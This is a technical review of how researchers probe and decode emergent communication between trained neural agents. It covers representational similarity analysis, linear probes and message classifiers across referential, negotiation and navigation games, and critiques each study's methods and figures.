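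Even if the pictures were the same, the speaker's LSTM decoder could use colour information that a linear probe misses. Suppose one unit is 0 for every blue object, +1 for red objects on the left and −1 for red objects on the right. If half the objects are blue and the red ones are split evenly between left and right, a single cut-off on that unit can classify at most 75 per cent of the objects correctly, but a decoder that responds to the unit's distance from zero can classify them all correctly. The low scores for shape may likewise understate what the speaker encodes.

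### Comparing whole networks

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Bouchacourt and Baroni borrowed from neuroscience, measures how closely the similarities between items in one network's representations match those in another's. It needs no labels, whereas a probe can only find properties that a researcher has thought to label.

To compare a speaker with a listener, a researcher runs the same $N$ images through both and stores the resulting vectors, $a_1, \dots, a_N$ from the speaker and $b_1, \dots, b_N$ from the listener. The next step is to compute the cosine similarity of every pair of speaker vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. This gives a list of $N(N-1)/2$ numbers. The listener's vectors give another list, with the pairs in the same order. The RSA score is the Spearman correlation between the two lists, which is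 the ordinary correlation after replacing each number with its rank:

$$\mathrm{RSA} = \rho\big(\{\cos(a_i, a_j)\}_{i<j},\ \{\cos(b_i, b_j)\}_{i<j}\big)$$

The calculation doesn't compare speaker vectors directly with listener vectors, so the two networks can have different numbers of units, as Peters and colleagues note. The same method can compare an agent with its input. Bouchacourt and Baroni used 4,610 test images, which make more than ten million pairs.

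A score of 1 means that both networks rank all the pairs in the same order, but corresponding units may still encode different properties. Rotating all of a network's vectors together can spread a property from one unit across every unit without changing any cosine. RSA therefore can't distinguish localized from distributed coding.

In an appendix, Lazaridou and colleagues use this kind of comparison on the speaker and listener of their image games, layer by layer. In the layers nearest the pixels, the correlation was between 0.91 and 0.97, depending on the game. It fell in the more abstract layers, to between 0.62 and 0.85 close to the message, and to 0.15 there when communication failed. That drop to 0.15 is stronger evidence about communication than the agreement near the pixels, since two networks of the same design are likely to process raw images in similar ways. Even a separate network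 trained to recognise objects in photographs correlated at 0.6 to 0.7 with the speaker's first three layers.

### Agreement without concepts

Bouchacourt and Baroni tested whether agents that communicate successfully come to encode the same things about a picture. They used a game that Lazaridou and two other researchers had published in 2017. Both agents receive two photographs of different things, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The speaker is told which is the target and sends one of 100 symbols. The listener receives the photographs in random order and picks one. In a harder variant, the two agents receive different photographs of the same two things.

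Each photograph passes through a network trained to recognise objects, and the agents receive 4,096 activations from near its top, where information about object categories is prominent. Bouchacourt and Baroni expected the agents' own representations to preserve this category structure, since the two photographs always show different concepts. They trained 100 pairs of agents on each variant of the game from different random starting weights, and counted a pair as successful if it won at least 80 per cent of validation games.

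| Game and outcome | Pairs | Speaker and listener | Speaker and input | Listener and input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs, successful | 96 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same photographs, failed | 4 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different photographs, successful | 19 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different photographs, failed | 81 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

In the game with the same photographs, successful partners agreed almost perfectly with each other and only weakly with the input. Failed pairs stayed closer to the input. During the first few hundred games, the speaker moved towards the input while the listener did not, and Bouchacourt and Baroni concluded that the agents had to drift away from the input to establish communication. That conclusion rests on only four failed pairs. In the variant with different photographs, the 81 failed pairs drifted about as far as the successful ones, so drift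 can also happen without communication.

Some pairs of photographs ended up with strange similarities in the agents. Two avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the speaker, while a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94. Photographs of the same concept became less alike on average. On a standardised scale, their similarity fell from 1.94 in the input to 0.57 in the speaker, and to 1.07 in the variant with different photographs. If the agents had only stopped distinguishing one avocado from another because the game never required it, these photographs should have become more alike.

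Bouchacourt and Baroni then tested the trained agents on random numbers instead of photographs. Pairs trained with both agents seeing the same photographs still won 95 per cent of the games, and pairs trained with the two agents seeing different photographs won 87 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent. Random numbers don't depict objects, so the agents didn't need concepts to win.

In a final test, the researchers drew 1,000 pairs of noise vectors and swapped which one was the target. The speaker's most probable symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of cases. They take this as a sign that the speaker compares the two inputs instead of just naming the target. But a speaker that ignored the distractor and named the target would also change its symbol whenever the two vectors had different names. Keeping the target and replacing the distractor would distinguish these two explanations. If the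 speaker does compare the inputs, its symbols may mean something like "the one with more of this pattern", which a label for a single image can't capture.

So a researcher who trained a probe for "avocado" on these agents might get a poor score and wrongly conclude that they had failed to communicate. A good score would not show that they had communicated about avocados either. RSA is dominated by whatever varies most in a hidden state, so the correlation with the input can be weak even if a smaller component still separates the concepts. Bouchacourt and Baroni did not train probes to look for such a component. Their results show that agents can agree with each other and refer successfully without relying on the concepts a researcher would look for, but do not show that those concepts are absent from the hidden state.

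Few researchers followed this up at first. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) observes that as long as agents coordinate, most studies still don't check whether they interpret their signals the same way.

### Better images, same drift

The problem persisted with newer visual networks. In *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues, 2024), each agent passed image vectors from DINOv2, a much stronger pretrained network, through its own learned layer. The agents had to tell apart two photographs from the same broad category. Over 15 runs, the speaker's and listener's representations again grew more alike while drifting away from the input, and the agents could again communicate about noise. The drift also appeared with other pretrained networks and with different limits on the messages.

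Kouwenhoven and colleagues then added a penalty to the training objective:

$$L_{\mathrm{RSA}} = (1 - \mathrm{RSA}_{sl}) + (1 - \mathrm{RSA}_{si}) + (1 - \mathrm{RSA}_{li})$$

The subscripts $s$, $l$ and $i$ stand for speaker, listener and input. The penalty is small only if all three agree, so the agents can't keep it small by drifting together. The penalty stopped the drift without reducing success on ordinary photographs. It did not improve results on Winoground, a set of image pairs that show the same things in different relations, such as a tree that fell on a car and a car that hit a tree. With the penalty, the agents still did better than chance on noise.

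The noise result makes the 2018 findings harder to interpret. These agents could communicate about noise even though they had kept the similarity structure of a network that represents objects well. Success on noise therefore doesn't show that the hidden states lack conceptual information, but the messages may not depend on that information even when the hidden states contain it.

Researchers often measure whether similar objects get similar messages and take a high score as a sign of structured language. Without the penalty, that score had a correlation of 0.838 with speaker-listener agreement across runs. Part of what looks like structure in the messages may therefore reflect how closely the two networks have aligned.

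### Features that transfer to other tasks

Changing what the agents see has worked better than changing the objective. *Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni, 2021) trained two large visual networks from random weights on 1.3 million photographs. The speaker sent one of 2,048 symbols, and the listener had to find the target among 128 images. In one condition, the researchers independently cropped, colour-shifted and blurred each agent's copy of the picture, so the agents could no longer rely on exact pixel values.

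When the two agents had separate networks, these alterations lowered success on new photographs from 91.2 to 81.5 per cent, and on noise from 43.4 per cent to 0.8, which is chance. Dessì and colleagues then froze the speaker's visual network and trained a linear classifier, in effect a probe, on its features to identify the object in a photograph from 1,000 categories. The classifier scored 59.0 per cent for the speaker trained with alterations and less than 5 per cent for speakers trained without them. The agents trained without alterations therefore won more games, but their features were less informative about object categories.

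Agreement between speaker and listener was again a poor guide to conceptual structure. The speaker-listener correlation in Dessì and colleagues' agents never fell below 0.96, about the level that Bouchacourt and Baroni found in agents with much less conceptual structure.

The probe's 59.0 per cent shows that the speaker learned something from the task, but gives no reason to regard what it learned as specific to signalling. SimCLR, a standard method for learning visual features, reached 60.6 per cent under the same training conditions. It also learns by matching altered copies of an image among many others, but its two halves exchange continuous vectors and never have to compress an image into a symbol. On three other image collections, the two methods came within about two points of each other. Telling images apart despite superficial changes therefore seems to be enough to produce these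 features, with or without a discrete code.

### Agents with frozen eyes

Several later studies do not train the agents' visual networks. In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023) froze seven existing visual networks and added small trainable layers for sending and receiving messages. The speaker's added layer has between 6,000 and 264,000 parameters, compared with more than 20 million in each visual network. Its messages are vectors of 16 or 64 numbers instead of symbols. Pairs with different visual networks found the target among 64 images 95.3 per cent of the time with the shorter messages and 99.2 per cent with the longer ones. All the pairs performed at chance on noise.

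This design handles vision in a frozen network and communication in added layers, so researchers can learn about communication only from the added layers. The frozen network can still limit what the agents share. Mahaut and colleagues used RSA to measure the similarity of each pair of visual networks, and found no significant relation between that similarity and the agents' success or speed of learning.

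Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, found the opposite. Their two agents look at altered copies of the same photograph and propose short strings of symbols for it. The listener keeps either the proposed string or its own, depending on which better fits its view of the picture, and then learns from that string. The agents share no reward and exchange no corrections. The researchers tried three pairs of frozen encoders. The RSA scores between the two encoders in each pair were 1.00, 0.42 and 0.07.

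The agents used strings less similarly as their encoders became less alike. The RSA score between the two agents' strings fell from 0.94 to 0.87 and then to 0.67. The proportion of strings that let the other agent pick the right photograph out of ten fell from 75.5 per cent to 62.0 and then to 35.5. With the least similar encoders, the strings also followed one agent's visual similarities more closely than the other's.

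The two studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Mahaut and colleagues' agents performed almost perfectly, so there was little variation for similarity to explain, and they learned from a shared objective through a wide continuous channel. Ochiai and colleagues' agents had only five symbols per string and no shared objective. Their result is still tentative because it comes from three pairings with three runs each.

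One of their controls shows again that agreement can be misleading, because agents can agree closely on a code that carries very little information. When the listener accepted every proposal, the two agents' strings still correlated at 0.77. But the agents used only three or four distinct strings on average, compared with about 91 under the normal rule, and the listener found the right photograph only 15.8 per cent of the time.

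Ochiai and colleagues point out that freezing the encoders leaves open whether communication changes perception. Answering that requires agents whose vision can still learn.

### What reaches the listener

Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games*, let the agents' visual networks learn and examined listeners as well as speakers. Their pictures show 64 kinds of object, one for each combination of four colours, four sizes and four shapes. They first trained visual networks to name the objects, and gave some of these networks a bias. To create a colour bias, for example, they adjusted the training labels so that all red objects counted as partly alike.

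Ohmer and colleagues measured a network's bias towards a property by comparing the similarities it assigned to objects with an artificial set in which two objects are alike only if they share that property. An ordinary network was already strongly biased towards colour, with an RSA score of 0.63 for colour, 0.10 for size and 0.06 for shape. They then made such a network the listener and trained it to understand a fixed speaker with a different bias. The listener's vision became more sensitive to shape and less to colour when the speaker's messages were mostly about shape, and more sensitive to size when they were mostly about size.

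Changes in the listener's visual network that follow the speaker's bias must come from the messages. The network was also still being trained on object naming during the game, which might have changed it too, but that task was the same whoever the speaker was. The listener's similarities also moved closer to the speaker's, except when both were biased towards colour from the start.

When all three properties are counted together, playing the game also brought the similarities closer to the true structure of the objects. The ordinary network started at 0.44. Listeners that learned a fixed language averaged 0.52, and listeners that developed a language jointly with the speaker averaged 0.54. Speakers improved slightly more than listeners.

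This result matters more to the question of a dedicated component than a high probe score would. Communication changed layers that the listener also uses to recognise objects, so the properties that a probe recovers from those layers may reflect both perception and communication.

None of these studies trained a probe on $z$, the listener's encoding of the message, which is a notable gap because anything decoded from $z$ must have come through the message. The nearest substitute is Ochiai and colleagues' test with ten photographs, in which one agent encodes the other's string and compares the encoding with images. The test measures how well the encoded string singles out a picture, but not whether it does so by colour, shape or a feature that has no name.

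### Single units and sparse subsets

Lazaridou and colleagues report only the accuracy of their linear probes, which doesn't show whether a few of the speaker's units encode position or all of them do.

Denamganaï, Missaoui and Walker (2023), in *Visual Referential Games Further the Emergence of Disentangled Representations*, come closest to a test of single units. A representation is disentangled if different units carry different properties. One of their measures, the mutual information gap, finds the two units that carry the most information about each property and subtracts one amount from the other:

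$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{I(z_{k}^{(1)}; v_k) - I(z_{k}^{(2)}; v_k)}{H(v_k)}$$

Here $v_k$ is one of $K$ properties, $z_k^{(1)}$ is the unit most informative about it, $z_k^{(2)}$ is the second most informative, and $H(v_k)$ is the uncertainty about the property. These $z$ are single units, not the listener's message encoding. With five equally common colours, $H$ is 2.32 bits. If the best unit carries 1.8 bits about colour and the next best carries 0.3, colour contributes a gap of 0.65. A high gap is good evidence that one unit stands out. A low gap can mean either that the property is spread over many units that each carry little, or that two units each carry all of it.

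The agents in this study had a visual network with 32 output units and played with 250 pictures of objects in five shapes, five colours and ten viewpoints. When each agent chose its messages by checking how it would itself understand them, the visual network was more disentangled on several measures than one trained with FactorVAE, a method designed to produce disentangled representations. The measures didn't always agree. Randomly silencing units just before the final decision during training improved one measure but worsened another, the gap.

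So a referential game can concentrate information about the referent in fewer units. But Denamganaï and colleagues had the two agents share a single visual network for speaking, listening and looking at the candidates. A unit that encoded colour would therefore be localized but not dedicated to any one of these tasks. The researchers also found no consistent relation between how disentangled the network was and how structured the messages were. The correlations were positive, negative or absent at different points in training.

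Other studies look for units or sparse features in the messages instead. Pitzer and Mihai (2026), in *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities*, trained a speaker that hears a sound to send ten bits to a listener that sees pictures, and then flipped individual bits. For one class of object, flipping the last bit reduced the listener's accuracy to chance, even though that bit had the same value for every class. The bit's effect depended on the other bits, so the code in the messages is distributed. The speaker's hidden units could still be specialised, since a layer with one unit per class could produce the same messages.

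Mahaut and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on their continuous messages. This network re-expresses each message vector as a combination of a few features from a set of 1,024. Some features matched recognisable kinds of picture, such as black dogs on white backgrounds. The speaker's added layer is linear, so each message is a weighted sum of the visual network's outputs. A feature of the message is therefore also a direction in the hidden state, though it may not correspond to any single unit there.

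*Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) adds an intervention that uses a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features, trained on the activations that two vision-language models pass to each other. The researchers set every feature at one position in the transmitted sequence to zero and decoded the result. This removes a whole position at a time, and only from what the agents transmit, so it can't identify which units inside the speaker produced the transmitted activations.

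None of these studies silenced individual hidden units in a speaker or listener to see whether reference became less accurate. A simpler test would give some evidence of how the information is spread across units: train the probe on one unit of $u$, then on the best two, then the best four, and track how quickly its accuracy approaches the full probe's. If a few units were enough to match the 95.3 per cent for position, the information would be available locally, even if other units carried copies of it. If accuracy rose slowly until most units were included, the code would be distributed.

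## What can be decoded from the messages themselves

In Lazaridou and colleagues' game D, the speaker encoded position without sending it. To find other such cases, a researcher needs both a probe on the hidden states and a second classifier trained to predict the same variable from the messages alone.

Comparing what can be decoded from messages with what can be decoded from hidden states is fair only if the two classifiers are about equally capable. Most message classifiers are recurrent networks because messages are sequences, and a recurrent network may decode a property from the messages that a linear probe fails to decode from the speaker's hidden state. The messages would then seem to encode a property that the hidden state never did.

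Messages are easier to test exhaustively than hidden states, because there are often only a few distinct ones. The best possible classifier is then a table that lists, for each message $m$, the value $v$ that most often accompanies it. Its accuracy is

$$\sum_m \max_v P(m, v)$$

and no other classifier can beat it. The formula also sets a ceiling. Game D has five messages and 25 combinations of colour and shape. If the combinations are equally common, nobody could name the right one from the message more than 20 per cent of the time. A low score can therefore mean that the agents use few messages, even if those messages are entirely about the property in question.

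### Private utilities in a negotiation

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of agents to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent has private utilities, numbers from 0 to 10 that set how much one item of each type is worth to it. The agents take turns, and either can end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. In the condition relevant here, they exchange strings of arbitrary symbols but never see each other's proposals. A selfish agent earns the value of its own share, while prosocial agents each earn the combined value of both shares.

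The researchers encoded the transcript of symbols with one LSTM and the item pool with another. Linear classifiers on top of these LSTMs predicted both agents' utilities and the accepted proposal, item by item.

| Pair | First agent's utilities (%) | Second agent's utilities (%) | Accepted proposal (%) | Proposal from the item pool alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 21 | 25 | 94 | 94 |
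| Prosocial | 26 | 81 | 80 | 57 |
| Baseline with a blank transcript and pool | 20 | 20 | 17 | |

In prosocial pairs, the second agent's messages reveal its utilities, while the first agent's reveal almost nothing because it mostly repeats one symbol. Although the task gives both agents the same abilities, Cao and colleagues conclude that one became a speaker, which shares its utilities, and the other a listener, which compares them with its own and works out the split.

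The classifier predicts the selfish pairs' accepted proposal with 94 per cent accuracy, against a 17 per cent baseline, but it does just as well without the transcript. Selfish agents propose taking everything on every turn, so the pool alone determines the proposal. For prosocial pairs, the transcript raises accuracy from 57 to 80 per cent, and only that increase is evidence about the messages. Predictions of the utilities don't require the same check, because the game draws the utilities independently of the pool.

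The "hidden utilities" in this paper are hidden from the partner. The classifiers use transcripts and item pools, not the agents' hidden states, though the word "hidden" makes the study easy to mistake for a probing study. The difference matters most for the selfish pairs. A probe might well recover a selfish agent's utilities from its hidden state, because they are part of its input, but the transcripts show that the agent hardly communicates them.

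### Changing which properties reach the channel

*Internal and external pressures on language emergence* (Rodríguez Luna, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) tests how the design of a game affects what the messages contain. Each picture shows one object, which has one of three shapes, three colours and two sizes and appears in one of nine grid cells. The listener has to pick the target from four pictures. Besides the ordinary game, there are three variants. In the first, the listener's copy of the target shows the object in a different cell. In the second, the two copies differ in brightness. In the third, some shapes and some shape-colour pairings are more common than others. The researchers trained agents on each version of the game, with and without a penalty that favours short messages and few symbols. They then trained recurrent classifiers to predict each property from the messages. The table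 gives averages over three runs and the RSA scores.

| Game | Penalty | Shape (%) | Colour (%) | Size (%) | Row (%) | Column (%) | RSA, speaker and listener | RSA, speaker and input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 56 | 84 | 86 | 98 | 98 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Object moved | No | 84 | 100 | 100 | 33 | 33 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Brightness changed | No | 54 | 82 | 81 | 100 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
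| Uneven frequencies | No | 80 | 91 | 94 | 99 | 98 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 53 | 45 | 60 | 93 | 96 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Object moved | Yes | 65 | 99 | 91 | 33 | 34 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Brightness changed | Yes | 36 | 67 | 60 | 99 | 100 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Uneven frequencies | Yes | 68 | 73 | 88 | 97 | 97 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Chance, as the paper lists it | | 33 | 33 | 50 | 33 | 33 | | |

When the object's position no longer helps the listener, position disappears from the messages, and colour and size become perfectly decodable. Yet the RSA correlation between the speaker's representations and the input barely changes. Without the penalty, it is 0.71 in the ordinary game and 0.69 when the object moves. The agents with the lowest correlation, 0.36, send messages that convey all five properties fairly well. This correlation is therefore a poor guide to what the speaker sends.

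Rodríguez Luna and colleagues didn't probe the hidden states, so it is unclear where position was lost. The speaker's visual network, which they pretrained separately for each version, might have discarded it. Or the speaker might still encode position and leave it out of its messages, as in game D.

When the object moves, the agents need to distinguish only 18 kinds of object, but they used about 29 distinct messages in a batch of 128 pictures. Rodríguez Luna and colleagues suspect that the speaker still treats location as relevant. However, the row and column classifiers score at chance, so the extra messages may reflect some other difference between pictures of the same object.

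They also credit uneven frequencies with the best results, since messages in that game convey every property well. Part of this advantage may arise because colour and shape are correlated. Their limits allow one colour to make up as much as 87 per cent of the objects of a given shape, so a classifier can guess colour from shape or shape from colour. If the test messages came from the same uneven world, the 33 per cent baseline is too low for both properties. The improvement in size, from 86 to 94 per cent without the penalty and from 60 to 88 with it, is better evidence that uneven frequencies help, because nothing in the design makes one size more common.

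The listener also seems to use information that the classifiers miss. In the ordinary game with the penalty, colour and size are only slightly more decodable than chance, and the messages seem to be mostly about position. A random distractor shares the target's cell one time in nine, so messages that gave only the cell would win about 85 per cent of the games, but the agents won 98 per cent. Their messages must therefore distinguish many objects within the same cell, either through combinations of symbols that the classifiers failed to learn or through visual details that none of the five labels describes.

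### Which agent talks about which object

In *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2019), one agent receives a fruit and the other receives two tools, and either agent can play either role. They take turns sending one of ten symbols until one of them picks a tool, and both earn a reward if it is the better tool for that fruit. Some tools are more useful than others whatever the fruit, so agents with memory but no communication channel choose correctly 88.5 per cent of the time, compared with 97.4 per cent for agents with a channel.

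The researchers trained recurrent classifiers on the conversations from successful games, using both agents' messages or only one agent's. As a baseline, they guessed categories based on how common each one is.

| Messages used | Fruit (%) | First tool (%) | Second tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents' | 37 | 31 | 24 |
| Fruit player's only | 37 | 23.3 | 16.7 |
| Tool player's only | 14.1 | 32 | 25 |
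| Baseline | 5.8 | 8.8 | 7.7 |

Each agent's messages are mainly about its own object. Adding the tool player's messages to the fruit player's doesn't improve predictions of the fruit. But each agent's messages also contain some information about the object only its partner can see. Bouchacourt and Baroni leave open whether this comes from correlations between fruits and tools in the data or from something closer to asking questions. If the fruit player's messages contain information about the tools that isn't a by-product of which games the researchers selected, that information must come from the conversation, because the fruit player has no other access to the tools. This would show that the fruit player had taken in what the tool player sent.

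An accuracy of 37 per cent is low for agents that choose the right tool 97 per cent of the time. The likely reason is that the game never requires them to name a fruit. The better tool depends on properties such as whether the fruit is hard or has a pit, and two fruits that call for the same tool can share a message. A classifier that predicted those properties instead of the fruit might be much more accurate.

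Bouchacourt and Baroni also trained the classifier on games in which agent A had the fruit and tested it on games in which agent B had it. Accuracy for the fruit fell from 42 per cent to 6.8 per cent, about the same as the baseline. The two agents had learned together and understood each other, yet they used different symbols for the same things. A single classifier trained on both agents' messages without sender labels would have to learn two codes, and might understate what either agent communicates.

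### Directions inside a building

Patel, Wani and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents*, studied agents in realistic three-dimensional buildings. A navigator sees the rooms from its own position and knows the colour of the cylinder it has to find. An oracle has a map showing all the objects and the navigator, but doesn't know which cylinder is the goal. At every step the two exchange messages twice.

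In one version of the task, each message is a pair of unrestricted numbers, which the researchers decoded with linear probes. A probe on the navigator's first message identified the goal's colour, one of eight, 69.7 per cent of the time. A probe on the oracle's second message identified the angle between the navigator's heading and the goal, sorted into four bins, 58 per cent of the time. The paper gives chance as 25 per cent, which assumes that the angle falls in each bin equally often. But a navigator on its way to a goal presumably faces it more often than not, so always guessing "ahead" might score well above 25 per cent.

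In the other version, a message consists of two probabilities that add up to one. The researchers sorted these messages into three symbols and had the classifier predict the symbol from the property, rather than the property from the symbol. The navigator sends one symbol for red, white and black cylinders and another for the remaining five colours. If the colours are equally common, even a classifier that made full use of the code could name the colour from the symbol only 25 per cent of the time. The researchers' classifier predicted the symbol from the colour almost perfectly.

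Predicting the colour from the message shows how much the message reveals about the colour, here just under one bit out of three. Predicting the message from the colour shows how far the colour determines the message. If the colour determines it completely, the symbol can't also depend on the navigator's surroundings, except where those vary with the colour. A high score for predicting the colour from the message would not rule out such a dependence. This conclusion applies only to the three symbols, since the exact probabilities may carry more information.

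Patel and colleagues chose random forests for this task because the oracle's code divides space along curved boundaries. Its three symbols correspond roughly to a goal behind the navigator, close in front of it and further ahead. A linear classifier that receives the goal's coordinates can only draw straight boundaries. A random forest can approximate curved ones because it combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which splits the data repeatedly at thresholds. The forest predicted the symbol from the coordinates about 89 per cent of the time, with equal numbers of examples for each symbol. Using a powerful probe is less of a concern here because its input is two coordinates instead of a rich hidden state. But the researchers appear to have divided the data by time step. Neighbouring steps of an episode are nearly identical, and some probably ended up in both the training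 and test sets, which would inflate the score.

When an episode has two goals, the navigator may use the same symbol for both colours, so the oracle can't always tell from the symbol which goal is current. The forest predicted the oracle's reply from the current goal's position 84 per cent of the time when the symbol identified that goal and 76 per cent when it didn't, so the oracle's replies seem to depend on what the navigator sent. The researchers also checked for other content, such as the best next action or whether the goal was in view, and found no strong signal.

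### Messages that depend on context

In *Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments*, Wolff, Mayer and colleagues (2024) trained two agents to keep two balls in play in a version of Pong. Neither agent could see the other, so both could go for the same ball. Agents with a communication channel earned more than four times the reward of agents without one.

Wolff and colleagues hypothesised that the messages convey which agent is higher on the screen. They trained a small neural network to predict this from both agents' messages, and another to predict it from everything one agent observes, including the message it receives. The first was right about 70 per cent of the time and the second about 90 per cent. In a second game, in which the agents collect targets, the networks predicted which target each agent would be moving towards five steps later. They scored just under 80 per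 cent from the messages in most versions and about 95 per cent from the observations.

The gap between 70 and 90 per cent might arise because the messages depend on context, so that a symbol indicates one thing when a ball is near the top and another when it is near the bottom, or because the observations give the answer without any message. If the two heights were independent and evenly spread, a classifier could correctly tell which agent is higher 75 per cent of the time from one agent's own height, which is better than it does from the messages alone. Deciding between these explanations requires a third classifier that receives only the observations, and the paper doesn't include one. Wolff and colleagues reply that they used only time steps at which changing the message noticeably changes the agent's action, and that the surroundings are ambiguous at those steps. Even if the surroundings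 leave the right move unclear, they could still indicate which agent is higher.

### Decoding without labels or hypotheses

Every classifier so far required correct labels and a guess about which variable to look for. Two recent methods each drop one of these requirements.

In *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (Cope and McBurney, 2025), the observer sees the messages and the listener's movements but not what either agent sees. The speaker knows the location of a goal on a grid, and the listener has to go there. Suppose the message is "0011" and the listener then moves right, right and up. If the listener takes the shortest route, the goal must be at least two columns to the right of the listener's starting point and at least one row above it, which rules out the two leftmost columns and the bottom row. Each further game with the same message rules out more locations, until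 few remain.

Cope and McBurney also trained a network to do this by guessing the starting point and the goal, then checking whether an optimal agent would have made the observed moves. On a grid of 25 cells, it found the goal about 50 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent by chance. It was right for 12 of the 25 goals and one step away for another 12. But the researchers generated the messages themselves, with one fixed message for each goal, and the movements came from the same policy that the decoder used as its model of a rational agent. Emergent codes are often less regular, and agents that have settled on one signal for two states would violate the assumption of optimal play that the inference depends on.

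*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) keeps the labels but automates the search for rules. Its algorithm groups the messages by the value of some property and finds the positions where every message in a group has the same symbol. It then discards positions that never vary in any group. The remaining patterns are candidate rules, such as "this symbol in the third position means that both shapes are unfilled circles".

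One experiment used pictures of two shapes in one of four spatial relations. In one version of the game, seven of the ten message positions never varied. The patterns in the other three depended on which shapes were present and whether they were filled, but none depended on the spatial relation. The speaker in this version averages its image features over the whole picture, which can remove spatial detail, so the relation may never have reached the part of the network that composes messages. Training a probe to predict the relation from the averaged features could test this.

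Failure to find a rule is also weaker evidence that the messages lack information than a classifier performing at chance. The algorithm removes rare messages and then requires a symbol to be constant across a group, so it misses anything the agents signal only most of the time. It also struggles with codes that have no reusable parts. With photographs, agents chose correctly about 95 per cent of the time, but for one speaker the algorithm found only long patterns that each stood for a single value, such as eight symbols for skateboarding.

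### Decoded content and its use

In *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (Zhang, 2026), two agents must meet at a treasure on a five-by-five grid, and each can send one of four symbols at every step. A classifier correctly predicted the sender's situation from its symbol 58 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for chance and 100 per cent for a fixed code that Zhang designed. The paper barely describes the classifier or the classes. The fixed code's score suggests that the classes are the four directions in which the treasure can lie, since the code signals those directions by definition.

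Zhang takes the 58 per cent as a sign that the agents' code is relevant to the task but opaque. But two symbols made up 77 per cent of the agents' messages, so if the four classes are equally common, even the best possible table could not exceed 73 per cent. The paper also reports an entropy of 2.6 bits for the symbols, when four symbols allow at most 2, so its figures are not fully reliable.

A larger problem is that these agents may not need to communicate. Each sees its own position and the treasure, so both could walk to the treasure in at most eight moves and wait there. The partner may therefore ignore the symbols, as the listener did in one version of Kharitonov and colleagues' number game. The experiment did not test the agents without a communication channel.

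No message classifier can rule this out, because it doesn't measure what the listener does. Testing for positive listening, meaning that the listener's behaviour depends on the messages, requires changing the messages, which some of these researchers did. Patel and colleagues found that when the goal was visible, replacing the oracle's messages with random ones did not change the navigator's performance. Yet the oracle uses most of its symbols to distinguish locations within the navigator's field of view, so much of what a classifier can decode from those messages is information the navigator often doesn't need.

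Message classifiers also don't show where either network holds the content. In Cao and colleagues' agents, a single hidden vector feeds separate parts of the network that compose messages, make proposals and decide whether to accept. The second agent's utilities might reach its messages through units that affect only the messages, or through units that also determine its proposals. Either route could produce the same transcripts and the same 81 per cent result.

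## Decoding task state and the partner's intent from hidden states

An agent that works with a partner can benefit from tracking the partner's goal, whether or not the two can exchange messages. If it does, a probe can decode that goal from the agent's hidden state. When the two also communicate, a researcher could easily mistake information the agent got by watching its partner for information it got from messages.

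### Defining intent and tracing its source

To decode "intent", a researcher needs a label to check the probe against. The simplest label is a goal that the experimenter assigned to the partner, but some studies use an outcome, such as where the partner ends up. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) defines intent as a set of concepts, such as the intention to pick up an onion, and trains a network to predict them using labels from the environment. Because this network was trained to represent intent, it is not evidence about what emerges without such training.

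A probe that decodes a partner's assigned goal should be interpreted differently from one that decodes where the partner ends up. The goal is fixed before anyone moves, but the partner's final position depends partly on what the probed agent does. If agent A takes the left-hand spot and B therefore goes right, a probe that predicts "B will go right" from A's hidden state may be detecting A's own plan.

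Suppose the experimenter draws B's goal $g$ at random for each episode and never shows it to A. A's hidden state $h_t$ depends on what A has observed so far, $o_{1:t}$, which includes B's visible movements, and on the messages A has received, $m_{1:t}$. The data processing inequality and the chain rule for mutual information then give

$$I(g; h_t) \le I(g; o_{1:t}) + I(g; m_{1:t} \mid o_{1:t})$$

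The first term on the right is what A could work out by watching, and the second is what the messages add. Without a channel, the second term is zero.

Many researchers train one network and give each agent a copy. The shared weights can't encode $g$, since they stay fixed while $g$ changes from episode to episode. But they can make B's movements easier for A to interpret, because the same network controls both agents. Sharing weights can also mean that features in A's hidden state that developed for pursuing its own goal happen to respond when a partner pursues its goal.

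### Three corridors

*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent? (Part 1)* is a 2026 post on the personal site of Calvin Cao, who is not the Cao of the negotiation study. It describes one small experiment in the three-corridor grid. Each agent is given a goal (left, centre or right) and can see its partner move, but not its partner's goal. If both enter a bottleneck at once, they collide and are penalised. The agents have no message channel and share all their weights. Their recurrent network keeps the layout of the grid, with 32 numbers for each of the 63 cells (2,016 in total).

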